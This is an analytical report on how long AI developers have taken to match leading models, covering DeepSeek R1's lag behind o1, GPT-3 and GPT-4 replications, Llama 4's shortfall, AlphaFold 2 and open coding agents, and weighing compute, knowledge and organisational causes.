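DeepSeek belongs to High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that had been buying chips for years to analyse financial data. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese publication 36Kr in 2024, in an interview quoted by WIRED, that the company's problem "has never been funding, but the export control on advanced chips". V3's pre-training and R1's later training together cost less than $6 million at rental prices, and High-Flyer was managing about $8 billion, which supports his claim about funding.

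The complaint about chips is harder to apply to R1, which DeepSeek trained in 12 days on a quarter as many H800s as it used for V3-Base. It had enough chips for that run, although it couldn't simply order more because the United States had banned H800 sales to China in 2023. A shortage could still have delayed R1 by slowing the pre-training of its base model, V3-Base, which took 55 days. Four times as many chips would have cut that to about 14 days at the same efficiency, saving up to 41 days if everything else was waiting for V3-Base.

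Chip shortages may also have helped DeepSeek prepare. Experts cited by WIRED attribute its efficient architecture and communication methods partly to the export controls, which forced it to save compute. A base model that needs less compute per token takes less compute to train by reinforcement learning, because it has to write millions of long answers during training. It is unclear how much of this efficiency work DeepSeek would have done without the controls.

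### Did DeepSeek learn from OpenAI's models?

Shortly after R1's release, Mark Chen, one of OpenAI's research leaders, wrote publicly that DeepSeek's paper showed it had "independently found some of the core ideas" behind o1. He was one of the few people who could compare the two methods, and he had little reason to flatter a competitor. But he said only "some" of the core ideas, so DeepSeek may have missed others. He was also judging what DeepSeek had published, and he couldn't tell from that where all its training data came from.

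Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* recounts press reports from that same month that people inside OpenAI suspected DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. If it did, that would have saved DeepSeek effort and compute. DeepSeek could have discovered its training method independently and still used OpenAI's answers as data.

During peer review, DeepSeek denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that V3-Base had been trained on some OpenAI text indirectly, because the web pages in its training data contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI models. It said web crawling had picked these up by accident, and denied deliberately adding such material in the last phase of pre-training.

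The dates support part of that denial. If V3-Base's training text really ends in July 2024, it can't include any o1-preview output. Any copying from o1 would have had to happen in post-training, and OpenAI showed users only summaries of the model's reasoning. DeepSeek could still have collected o1's final answers, or longer explanations from GPT-4o. In the Qwen2-Math-7B experiment, a model released before o1-preview still learned to reason better from rewards alone, although its 22.3% is far below R1's score.

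Outside researchers mostly believe DeepSeek's rebuttal. Huan Sun of Ohio State University told Scientific American that it was "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, couldn't be completely sure that R1 was trained without OpenAI examples. But based on other laboratories' attempts to replicate the work, he thought the training recipe was probably good enough without them.

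Those replications show that distillation was unnecessary, but they don't show that DeepSeek avoided it. The training data would be better evidence. DeepSeek says it gave the data to the referees as an attachment, but its preprint has a placeholder where the public link should be. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover of Nature?*, a post by an AI governance researcher, calls for mandatory data documentation and independent audits in such cases.

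The dispute over whether DeepSeek relied on OpenAI's outputs matters here mainly because it affects how well R1's four-month lag generalizes to other models. If DeepSeek did rely on them, a leader that guarded its outputs better might have stayed ahead longer. Otherwise, the public announcement and DeepSeek's own experiments were enough for it to follow that quickly.

### Why a short lag can follow a large knowledge gap

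The four-month lag is counted from o1-preview's release, so it leaves out how long OpenAI had already known the central idea and may understate its lead in knowledge. In November 2023 the press described a reasoning project at OpenAI called Q*, which outsiders widely believe led to o1. If OpenAI had the central idea by the middle of 2023, it was more than a year ahead when it released o1-preview. DeepSeek then closed most of that gap in 69 days.

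DeepSeek could follow so quickly partly because o1-preview's release showed other teams that training a model to reason with reinforcement learning could work. Before September 2024, a team whose reinforcement learning trials failed at 7 billion parameters might reasonably have given up. After the release, it had a reason to try a larger model. Interconnects argues that new training recipes rarely protect a company for long, because a demonstration motivates others to find them and details often leak.

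The experiments were also quick. DeepSeek could have done fifteen full-size R1-Zero runs, one after another, in the 130 days on the same 512 chips, and many more trials on smaller models. Meta's 405-billion-parameter model took about 78 days to pre-train on 32 times as many chips. A follower can therefore correct a wrong guess about reinforcement learning within a week or two, compared with the three months or so it may lose to one about a large pre-training run.

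DeepSeek had also learned some of what it needed before o1-preview came out in September 2024. It had worked on GRPO and mathematical reasoning since at least February, so eleven months is a fairer minimum for developing the whole method. A laboratory starting from nothing in September would have had more to learn.

Finally, people remember R1 because it was fast. Within about three months, at least fifteen projects had set out to replicate o1, and most had not matched it by January. The time the fastest project took understates how hard the problem was for a typical one.

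### Dividing the 130 days

If DeepSeek had had every input on 12 September, it would still have needed 12 days for training, plus time to prepare data, test the model and publish it. If all of this took 1 to 1½ months, DeepSeek could have avoided the other 2¾ to 3¼ months of the lag. The dates and chip-hours above come from DeepSeek and Epoch AI, but every range below is an inference.

| Cause | Months saved by removing it alone | Reasoning |
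|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | 0 to 3 | The full recipe on day one could have given a release in late October on a smaller base, but no saving if DeepSeek insisted on V3-Base and finished it in December |
| Waiting for V3-Base | 0 to 1½ | R1-Lite-Preview suggests a working method by early November |
| Chips | 0 to 1⅓ | Four times as many would have cut V3's pre-training by 41 days, which are part of the wait for V3-Base |
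| Choosing not to release earlier | 0 to 2 | DeepSeek could have published R1-Lite-Preview's parameters on 20 November |
| Data and engineering | 0 to ½ | A guess, covering tests for thousands of programming problems and the reinforcement learning software |
| Funding | 0 | Liang's statement, and a bill under $6 million |

These months overlap, so they can't be added. The fourth row also depends on whether R1-Lite-Preview matched o1-preview outside mathematics, and DeepSeek claimed a match only on two mathematical benchmarks. If R1-0528 counts as the first real match, there are another four months to explain.

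A reasonable middle estimate is that missing knowledge accounts for about a month and a half of the lag. DeepSeek took 69 days to release R1-Lite-Preview, and with a known recipe it could probably have done so in three or four weeks. This estimate assumes DeepSeek was still searching for the method when o1-preview came out. If it had already given up on tree search and process rewards over the summer, it learned less from the release and the estimate is too high. If it was still trying them in October, perhaps because outsiders expected o1 to work that way, it lost most of those six weeks because OpenAI hadn't disclosed its method.

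## How long did catching up take when the method had been published?

OpenAI published most of the recipe for GPT-3, yet open developers took about two years to produce anything comparable, longer than they later took to match GPT-4. The GPT-3 paper appeared on 28 May 2020. It gave the architecture, the model sizes, the mix of training data and settings such as the learning rate. The largest version had 175 billion parameters and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, so readers could work out the training compute:

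6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP,

about a sixtieth of the usual estimate for GPT-4. OpenAI withheld the model's parameters, the dataset itself and the software that spread the training over many chips. A follower therefore knew nearly everything except the practical know-how.

Meta released OPT-175B, its copy of GPT-3, on 3 May 2022, according to Hugging Face's *OPT* page. This was 705 days, or 23 months, after the GPT-3 paper. According to Meta's paper, *OPT* (2022), anyone could get the versions with up to 66 billion parameters, but researchers had to apply for the full-size one. OPT-175B therefore wasn't strictly an open-weight model.

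OPT-175B may not have matched GPT-3. In the main study of the episode, Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), Ben Cottier counted it as a successful copy because its accuracy was only about 2% lower on average across 14 benchmarks. He later wrote that he probably would not do so again. If OPT-175B doesn't count, the lag was longer than 23 months. Meta's first Llama models appeared 33 months after GPT-3, and the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks in Meta's tests. They too were at first available only to approved researchers.

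Companies that kept their models closed caught up much sooner. The dates below are mostly Cottier's estimates of when training ended.

| Model | Developer | Ready by | Compared with GPT-3 | Who could download it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2020 | Better | Nobody outside |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up | June 2021 | Similar | Nobody outside |
| PaLM | Google | November 2021 | Better | Nobody outside |
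| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI, a volunteer collective | January 2022 | Worse | Anyone |
| OPT-175B | Meta | January 2022 | Slightly worse, perhaps much worse | Approved researchers |
| BLOOM | BigScience, an open collaboration | July 2022 | Similar at first sight, probably worse | Anyone |
| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University, with Zhipu | August 2022 | Probably better | Approved applicants at first |

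### What Cottier studied

Cottier did case studies of nine models, including GPT-3. Seven were "GPT-3-like", which he defined as dense models that predict text and took at least 10²³ FLOP to train. He included two weaker models because they were interesting for other reasons. He spent about 500 hours on the project and consulted about 30 experts, about 17 of whom had worked on large language models.

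He separated replication from incremental research. In a replication, the developer trains a model from scratch with an identical architecture and gets within 2% of the original's benchmark results. In incremental research, the developer changes the method somewhat and gets a comparable or better model. By this definition, only Meta and EleutherAI had clearly set out to replicate GPT-3, and only Meta had succeeded. The other developers wanted a larger model, a Korean or Chinese one, or something novel enough to publish. The 23 months therefore measure how long it took someone to make and share a copy, while DeepMind needed only seven months to build a better model.

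His cost estimates, with 90% confidence intervals, are:

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All compute, including experiments | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

The final run became about seven times cheaper mainly because Meta used A100 chips, while OpenAI had used the older V100. The second row is much less certain because Cottier estimated the total cost by multiplying the final run's cost by about three (range two to five), based on one expert's opinion and his own intuition.

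He ranked compute as the main obstacle to building such models, followed by skilled machine-learning and engineering staff. Every developer that succeeded had roughly $1 million to $10 million to spend on compute. He estimated that compute for an average project cost 16 times as much as salaries (3 to 81 times) and 31 times as much as collecting the raw data (7 to 97 times). He was 85% confident that every publicly known GPT-3-like model had come from a company that did machine-learning research and had more than $10 million in capital, or from a collaboration with one.

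He didn't give a probability for the ranking. He reported medium to high confidence in his account of past events, but warned that many of his figures span an order of magnitude and that all the cases come from one narrow field.

Skill and money can partly replace each other. Cottier modelled the compute budget as

budget = *K* × *C* × *d* / *u*.

*C* is about $0.8 million, the list price of renting enough A100 time for GPT-3's training compute if the chips ran at full theoretical speed. *K* is total compute divided by the compute for the final run, *d* is the fraction of the list price that the developer pays, and *u* is the fraction of full speed that the chips reach. An expert team with its own hardware might have *K* = 2, *d* = 0.3 and *u* = 0.5, and spend about $1 million. A less experienced team that rents its chips might have *K* = 5, *d* = 0.63 and *u* = 0.3, and spend about $8.6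 million. Using rounded figures, he concluded that only three to seven leading laboratories could have done it for $2 million, but that four people with two years of combined full-time experience could have done it for $10 million.

### Does the long lag point to compute?

Even if GPT-3's recipe was public and followers weren't waiting for knowledge, they weren't necessarily waiting for compute. Compute was the most expensive remaining input, but a different one could have caused the delay.

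The Tsinghua team behind GLM-130B was probably waiting for compute, because it began training ten days after Zhipu offered it computing power. The team received the offer on 26 April 2022, tested for another week and began training on 768 A100s on 6 May. It announced the finished model on 4 August.

Meta's OPT project took 78 days, including 33 days of training, which ended in January 2022. The project therefore began around October 2021, almost 17 months after the GPT-3 paper. Meta published the results four months after training ended. It used 992 A100s, each running at 147 trillion operations a second, which was enough to perform all of GPT-3's training computation in 25 days. Meta seems to have rented them from Microsoft, since the web page *OPT-175B* notes that the project's logs are full of terms specific to Microsoft's Azure cloud.

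Part of the wait may have been for better chips. At the speed OpenAI reportedly reached on V100s, Meta would have needed about 5,600 of them to do the same work in the same time. That would have been harder, but even GPT-3's original $12 million cost was small for Meta. Most of the 17-month delay was probably because Meta had not yet decided to copy GPT-3, though Cottier's study doesn't establish why Meta started when it did.

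Cottier found a different obstacle at the richest companies. DeepMind and Google already had the chips, engineers and data, but hadn't realized how useful such models were or how predictably making them larger would improve them. A former Google engineer told him that the company clearly had the resources to build an equivalent even before OpenAI did, but that it might not have been a priority. Cottier guessed that GPT-3 brought forward both companies' work on larger models by six months, with a range of 1 to 18. His ranking of obstacles is therefore an average over very different developers, and it fits those that wanted a GPT-3 but couldn't afford one better than it fits DeepMind and Google.

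### What the paper left for followers to find out

Cottier also estimated that if OpenAI had published its training code, EleutherAI would have finished about two months sooner (one to six months) and Meta about two weeks sooner (one to six weeks). The lack of a large enough dataset, and of code to prepare one, delayed EleutherAI by about four weeks. OpenAI's published settings probably saved a follower 8% of its total compute. These are all rough guesses by Cottier, but they suggest that missing code accounts for very little of the 23 months Meta took.

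The published recipe also had a flaw that nobody outside DeepMind could easily have known about until March 2022. That month DeepMind published new scaling experiments, with a formula for the error a model makes when it predicts text:

error = 1.69 + 406.4 / *N*^0.34 + 410.7 / *D*^0.28,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. For GPT-3 the second term is about 0.06 and the third about 0.25, so most of the avoidable error came from too little text. Cottier calculated that 15 billion parameters and 1.17 trillion tokens would give the same total with 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP, a third of what GPT-3 took.

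EleutherAI used 9.3 × 10²² FLOP on its 20-billion-parameter model, by the higher of Cottier's two figures. That was almost enough to train a GPT-3 equivalent, if EleutherAI had known the better ratio of text to parameters and had the text. The lower figure, 5 × 10²², is about half of what it needed. Its apparent shortage of chips was therefore partly a lack of knowledge, which the GPT-3 paper could not supply because OpenAI didn't have it either.

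Some followers also didn't use everything that was public. Yang (2023), in *Why did all of the public reproduction of GPT-3 fail?*, compared the published papers to see why OPT-175B and BLOOM fell short. His slides on the same question list, among other differences, that OpenAI and Google had filtered their training text with a good quality classifier, while Meta and BigScience had not. Followers could read about that step, so they left it out because of judgement or effort rather than secrecy.

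### What the training log records

Meta published its day-to-day log of the OPT run so that others could build on the work, as Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* explains. The log is 114 pages long and covers months of round-the-clock work by nine people, according to the forum post *Facebook Research's Metaseq Lab Notebook*.

*OPT* reports that hardware failed so often that, over two months, the team restarted the run by hand at least 35 times and software restarted it automatically an estimated 70 times or more. A talk on sam.onl (2026) adds that the team removed more than 100 machines from the cluster, and compares these figures with the 419 unexpected failures in 54 days of the Llama 3.1 405B run. Per chip per day, OPT's restarts were nearly four times as frequent as Llama's failures. The two counts don't cover quite the same events, but they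 suggest that Meta learned a good deal about running large jobs between the two runs.

Training was also unstable. Sometimes the error shot up, and the team had to go back to a saved copy of the model. The team couldn't get one activation function (the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input) to work with low-precision arithmetic, and *Lessons from OPT logbook* records that it used a simpler one. The abstract of a talk about the project at @Scale, an engineering conference, lists the limits of small experiments as one of its topics.

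*OPT-175B* reports that the training job was running 52% to 59% of the time. 33 days of training would therefore take eight or nine weeks, so interruptions delayed Meta by about a month. That is a long delay for one training run, but short compared with the 17 months before it. A less experienced team might have lost far more time or given up, which supports Cottier's decision to rank skilled staff second.

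### Who would pay, and who chose not to

Groups without money of their own needed a sponsor to get compute. EleutherAI used free chips, first through a Google program that was too small to train a model the size of GPT-3, and then from CoreWeave, a cloud company that wanted someone to test its new hardware. French research agencies gave BigScience about €3 million worth of computing time. AI21 Labs paid for its own model, which cost a few million dollars, a large part of the $34.5 million it had raised.

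Thousands of companies could have afforded as much, but hardly any tried. Cottier notes that outsiders can't observe decisions not to pay, so looking only at completed models may lead us to overestimate how decisive money was. A sponsored group's apparent shortage of chips also reflects its sponsor's decision about how many to give.

EleutherAI is the hardest case to classify. It was founded to copy GPT-3. Sid Black, the main contributor to its 20-billion-parameter model, told Cottier that the group could probably have done it with more chips from CoreWeave. He later put the chance that the group had the necessary skills at 40 to 50%. His colleague Stella Biderman also said they had been short of compute. But one participant said that EleutherAI could have trained a full-size model and chose not to, partly to avoid speeding up a race.

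These accounts may refer to different times or different offers of chips. The technical record isn't enough to resolve the disagreement, because a group that had decided against a full-size model would also have stopped asking for the chips to train one. If the participant is right, EleutherAI's failure to replicate GPT-3 is weak evidence that compute was the obstacle.

Other developers held back finished work. DeepMind published its paper on Gopher a year after training ended, which Cottier estimates was about nine months later than necessary. It never released the parameters, and one of its researchers told Cottier that this was to limit the spread of systems that could do harm. If DeepMind had released Gopher when it was ready, the open lag would have been seven months. The remaining sixteen months before OPT-175B therefore depended on what capable companies chose to share as well as on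 what poorer groups could afford.

### What carries over to GPT-4

Open developers took longer to match a model whose recipe was public than one whose recipe was secret, so secrecy alone can't explain the sixteen months between GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B. In both cases, most of Meta's delay came before training began, and Meta could have started sooner if it had wanted to. Meta also faced engineering problems in both cases that OpenAI's papers would not have solved, such as keeping thousands of its own chips working together.

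But this doesn't show that keeping GPT-4's methods secret caused no delay, because other things also changed between 2020 and 2023. ChatGPT had given companies a commercial reason to compete, and Meta had already ordered chips for Reels. Either could have shortened the second lag enough to hide a delay caused by missing knowledge.

Cottier's figure of 8% for published settings doesn't apply to GPT-4's followers either. It is for a follower that already knows the architecture and the data mix, and they had to choose those as well. Mistakes had also become more expensive because the training runs were so much larger. On the other hand, followers already knew that larger models were worth building. DeepMind and Google had learned that from GPT-3, and it was probably the most valuable thing in the 2020 paper.

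## How long did developers take when hardware was not the obstacle?

Google owned a vast stock of AI chips when OpenAI released GPT-4, and it had known since GPT-3 that large language models were worth building. Google still took eleven to fourteen months to match GPT-4, only two to five months less than Meta took. A shortage of chips can't explain much of Google's delay, so the causes must be missing knowledge, organisation, data, testing or choice.

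Most companies with that much hardware keep their models closed. For them, the lag is the time between the leader's release and the release of a matching model, whether or not anyone can download it.

### Who matched GPT-4, and when

| Developer | Model | Date | Days after GPT-4 | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro, first version | 15 February 2024 | 338 | none |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 352 | 126.9 |
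| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro, May version | 14 May 2024 | 427 | 127.1 |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 405B | 23 July 2024 | 497 | 129.0 |
| Mistral AI | Mistral Large 2 | 24 July 2024 | 498 | 127.5 |
| xAI | Grok-2 | 13 August 2024 | 518 | 130.8 (December version) |

The dates and scores come from Epoch AI, whose index gives GPT-4 125.8, though scores shift by up to about a point between editions. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it. No later model has led for 100 days, and the median lead has been about seven weeks.

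Claude 3 Opus won by only one point, well within the margin of error, but a very different test, Chatbot Arena, gives nearly the same date. People there vote for the better of two anonymous answers, and Claude 3 Opus took first place in late March 2024. Willison (2024) wrote that "it took that year for anyone else to catch up". OpenAI regained first place by 12 April with a new version of GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *Updated GPT-4 is ahead of Claude 3 Opus in the Chatbot Arena* (2024). Google may have caught up slightly before Anthropic with Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which subscribers could use from early February, but that model never led Epoch AI's index.

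Meta spent roughly 4½ to 7 months training and testing its 405B model once it had what it needed. If Google and Anthropic took about as long, the other 4 to 7 months of their lag went to everything else, including working out what OpenAI had done.

Anthropic is the less clear case of the two. Its Claude 2, released in July 2023, scored 119.4, and Epoch AI speculatively estimates that it used less than a fifth of GPT-4's training compute. Anthropic may have lacked the chips for a larger run, or it may have preferred a smaller model. Google clearly had enough hardware, but its Gemini 1.0 Pro, released in December 2023, scored 116.7, slightly below OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 Turbo.

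All the developers in the table reached GPT-4's level within six months of one another, despite large differences in hardware. If chips had been Meta's main obstacle, Google should have finished much further ahead. Perhaps most of the developers only started serious work after ChatGPT or GPT-4 came out, and a model of that size takes about a year to plan, train and test.

### What people took with them to xAI and Mistral

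Elon Musk announced his company xAI in July 2023, four months after GPT-4's release. Its early staff included Igor Babuschkin, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and Christian Szegedy, a well-known Google researcher. Grok-2 came out thirteen months after the announcement.

The final training run probably took little of that time. Musk said xAI trained Grok-2 on about 24,000 H100s, and Epoch AI estimates that this took 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If each chip ran as fast as Meta's did, the run would have taken 36 days. xAI spent the other twelve months recruiting, setting up hardware, gathering data, writing software, training earlier models and turning Grok-2 into a product.

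Former Meta and DeepMind researchers founded the French company Mistral in the spring of 2023. So many of its people came from Meta's research laboratory that Cloutier and colleagues call their departure the "Mistral exodus". About fifteen months later, Mistral released Large 2, just one day after Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, even though Meta had a head start in staff, software and chips. Large 2 scored a point and a half lower than Meta's model but used a little over half the training compute.

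The example of the two start-ups suggests that experienced people bring much of the necessary know-how with them. But it's hard to know how much of it came from OpenAI or DeepMind, and much of it was public by the summer of 2024. A fair test would compare these start-ups with an equally well-funded one staffed by newcomers.

Hiring did not make xAI as efficient as its best competitors. Training Grok 3, from February 2025, took an estimated 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about a hundred times as much as DeepSeek-R1, yet Grok 3 scored slightly lower (139.1 against 139.7). Epoch AI thinks Grok 3 and its successor, Grok 4, are probably inefficient for their size. Grok 4 still matched OpenAI's o3 in July 2025, twelve weeks after o3's release. xAI seems to have known enough to use a huge cluster, and to have made up for worse training methods with more compute.

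Rich companies can also buy knowledge by hiring the people who have it. Epoch AI estimates that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. A developer with little money therefore has more trouble getting both chips and know-how, so it is hard to tell from its record how much each shortage slowed it down.

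### Who matched o1, and when

| Developer | Model | Date | Days after o1-preview | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | QwQ-32B-Preview | 28 November 2024 | 77 | none |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 19 December 2024 | 98 | 136.3 (January version) |
| DeepSeek | R1 | 20 January 2025 | 130 | 139.7 |
| xAI | Grok-3 mini | 19 February 2025 | 160 | 141.1 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 165 | 141.8 |
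| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 194 | 144.9 |

On the same index, o1-preview scored 135.9 and the full o1 scored 142.7. Google's first reasoning model roughly matched o1-preview, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model from another company to pass the full o1. OpenAI's reasoning models therefore led for 194 days, compared with 352 for GPT-4.

DeepSeek released R1 before xAI and Anthropic released their reasoning models, although both companies had far more hardware. Developing R1's method took little compute, so a larger cluster would have saved little time.

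The closed companies also had earlier work to build on. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI had hinted at its direction by publishing work on process rewards and hiring Noam Brown, a researcher known for poker-playing programs. By mid-2024 every major laboratory was publishing research on letting models compute for longer before they answer. These companies therefore learned some of what they needed before September 2024, and counting from o1-preview leaves that learning out.

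Anthropic's 165 days may reflect its priorities more than its ability. Cloutier and colleagues observe that it reported scores on the reasoning benchmarks like other developers but never competed for first place, because it was focused on making Claude the default tool for programmers. It also had less reason to hurry. On 22 October 2024, 40 days after o1-preview, it released an update of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that scored 134.3 without long chains of thought, which is within the margin of error of o1-preview's score.

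### The report that Anthropic needed two weeks

Anthropic is rumoured to have worked out the method far sooner. Anson Ho, who wrote Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, says in a footnote that he heard by word of mouth that Anthropic had reimplemented reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement. He finds this believable, but he names no source and doesn't describe what Anthropic had built.

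Two weeks is at least physically possible. DeepSeek's main reinforcement learning run for R1-Zero took a little over eight days, so a team that guessed the right method immediately could have finished a similar run in that time. Trials on smaller models could have finished much faster. The claim is more plausible if Anthropic was already experimenting with reasoning. "Reimplemented" could mean anything from a small model that improved when it thought for longer to something close to a finished product.

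If the rumour is true, Anthropic spent about two weeks of the five and a half months before Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release finding the basic method. It may have spent the rest scaling the method up, extending it to programming, fitting it into a product or testing the result. Outsiders see only the release, so they can't tell whether a company took two weeks or five months to find the method.

Testing alone could account for much of Anthropic's lag behind o1-preview. If Anthropic had spent 114 days testing Claude 3.7 Sonnet before release, as Cloutier and colleagues assume it did for Claude Fable 5, it would have finished training the model in early November 2024, 51 days after o1-preview came out. Testing probably took less time than that, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was less capable than Claude Fable 5 and needed fewer safety checks, but even half of 114 days would be about a third of the lag.

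Release dates also don't show how long the leader took to develop a model. Ho points out that OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it. If o1 grew out of the Q* project, OpenAI may have spent a year or more turning the idea into a model. A competitor that needed only two weeks for a first version would have saved most of that time by knowing that the idea worked and roughly how.

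### Why did Llama 4 fall behind?

DeepSeek published R1 and its training recipe 75 days before Meta released the first Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on 5 April 2025. Meta had far more hardware than DeepSeek.

Even so, Maverick, the stronger of the two models, scored only 133.0 on the ECI. It was level with DeepSeek-V3 from December, 6.7 points below R1 and 12 points below Gemini 2.5 Pro. Closed models had passed Maverick's score in September 2024, so it was almost seven months behind them when it was released. Cloutier and colleagues write that Maverick "squashed" the momentum that R1 had given open models.

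A lack of chips is a poor explanation. Epoch AI estimates Maverick's training compute at 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which the 16,384 chips that trained Llama 3.1 405B could have performed in about four days. The estimate may leave out some of the work, because Meta trained some Llama 4 models alongside a much larger one that was still learning itself. But Meta plainly had the hardware to train a stronger model than Maverick. (Maverick wasn't a failure by every measure, since it scored four points more than the 405B model with about a seventeenth of the training compute.)

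Meta hadn't yet trained its models to reason at length, but that can explain only part of why it fell behind R1. Maverick was also four points behind DeepSeek's March 2025 update of V3, which wasn't a reasoning model either, so Meta's base model or its ordinary post-training must have been weaker too.

The best evidence about the base model is Meta's own *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), which describes how the company spent nine months rebuilding its pre-training, changing the architecture, optimisation method and data selection. To measure the improvement, Meta trained a series of small models with the new recipe, fitted a curve to the results and worked out that matching Maverick would take less than a tenth of the compute the old recipe needed.

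Part of that gain is ordinary progress, because a year passed between the two models. But a tenfold gain is four times the 2.5-fold yearly improvement that Cunningham and colleagues cite for pre-training at the frontier. Meta says the new recipe also beats the leading base models available for comparison, which suggests that the rest of the gain came partly from the Llama 4 recipe being behind the field and partly from the new one being ahead. But the comparison is Meta's own, and the people who built the new recipe had an interest in making the improvement look large.

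A weak recipe was therefore probably one direct cause of Llama 4's poor showing. The reason for the weak recipe is less clear, given that DeepSeek had already published so much of its own. Meta may not have had time in 75 days to change a model it was about to release. Its managers may also have made poor choices or organised the work badly, but Meta hasn't published a project history that would settle this.

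Meta then hired many researchers from outside and put a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, in charge of the next model under Alexandr Wang. Fortune (2026) reports that it also had a separate unit build what an internal memo called a "data engine" to improve the models. These steps fit a shortage of knowledge and good organisation better than a shortage of chips, although Meta's managers may have misjudged the cause of the failure.

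Meta released the result, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026. It scored 154.6, a level closed models had first passed about four months earlier. Meta had improved on Maverick by 21.5 points in a year, while the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI.

Opinions differ on how complete the recovery was. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis thought Muse Spark had closed the gap with the frontier in one release, but that the model scored only 1,427 on a test of office work, against 1,676 for GPT-5.4. SemiAnalysis suggests that Muse Spark could even be called a relative regression from Llama 3. In July 2024, Llama 3.1 405B had come within about a month of the best closed model.

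Meta had money, chips and newly hired experts, and it needed about nine months to replace a weak training recipe. This did not shorten the lag for open-weight models, because Meta kept its new model, Muse Spark, closed.

### A case where training was cheap: AlphaFold 2

These companies are an imperfect test of how long missing knowledge delays a follower, because they differ from open developers in more than hardware. Long safety tests and other priorities lengthen their lags, while other differences shorten them. For example, many have offices in or near San Francisco, where researchers change jobs and gossip, so they probably learn more about one another's methods than a company in Hangzhou can. Subtracting the months spent on training and testing from a company's lag therefore gives, at best, an upper limit on the time it spent acquiring the missing knowledge.

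AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein-folding program, allows a cleaner comparison because academic biologists badly wanted such a program and had enough computing power to train one. They could also already download large public collections of protein structures. DeepMind presented the program's results at the end of November 2020 at CASP14, a contest in which teams predict the shapes of proteins before the measured shapes are public.

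An academic team trained RoseTTAFold for four weeks on 64 V100 chips. Epoch AI estimates that this took about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, half its estimate for AlphaFold 2. Epoch seems to have assumed a peak of about 30 trillion operations a second per chip, but a V100 can reach four times that on suitable work, so RoseTTAFold may have used as much compute as AlphaFold 2 or more. Either way, this is tiny by the standards of language models. The chips that trained Llama 3.1 405B could have done 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP in under four minutes.

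The team had only a rough outline of how AlphaFold 2 worked. It knew that the network went straight from a set of related protein sequences to a finished shape, without separate programs for the stages in between. It also knew that the network used attention, the main mechanism in the Transformer, and that its last part treated a rotated protein as the same protein.

A small team, largely unhindered by hardware, data or motivation, built RoseTTAFold in about seven months from a few high-level hints about AlphaFold 2. It came most of the way to matching AlphaFold 2, but its accuracy score was about 80% against 90%, which left it twice as far from a perfect score.

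Nobody knows how long the remaining ten points would have taken. DeepMind published its full method on 15 July 2021, the same day the RoseTTAFold paper appeared, and after that nobody had to find the rest unaided. Seven months is therefore less time than that team would have needed to match DeepMind fully on its own. It may also be too short for a language model with equally few clues, because a team that can train a whole model in four weeks on 64 chips finds out quickly when it has guessed wrong.

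## What has held open developers back in matching closed coding agents?

A coding agent is a language model that works on software over many steps, reading and editing files, running commands, and trying again after errors. Open developers published a general method for training such models months before the closed models they later matched came out, so they weren't waiting for the basic idea. They had much less compute than the closed developers, and they probably saw less of how people used their models. Some of them may also have trained on the closed models' answers, which makes the delays harder to interpret.

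| Closed model | Open-weight model that matched it | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | Kimi K2.6, 20 April 2026 | 147 days (4.8 months) |
| GPT-5.2, 11 December 2025 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months |
| Claude Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | Kimi K3, 16 July 2026 | 37 days |

These matches are on the composite that Cloutier and colleagues built from four tests of programming, web research and office work. The last delay is too short to be a real replication. Moonshot almost certainly didn't train K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, in the 37 days after Anthropic released Fable 5, so the two companies must have been working in parallel. (Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July and promised the parameters by 27 July, which would add 11 days.)

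K3 was further behind on a broader measure. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), the analyst scaling01 calculated a preliminary ECI score of 155.5 for K3, which put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the closed frontier. Moonshot AI also acknowledged in its announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), that K3 trails Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. By early December the best open-weight model was K3.1 Pro, which Raschka put 64 days behind at release.

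Open developers have improved most visibly at long tasks. On SWE Marathon, a test of long programming tasks, Moonshot AI reports 42 points for K3, 35 for Fable 5 and 13 for GLM-5.2, which came out about a month before K3. The comparison is rough, because Moonshot ran some of the models itself and took GLM-5.2's score from Z.ai.

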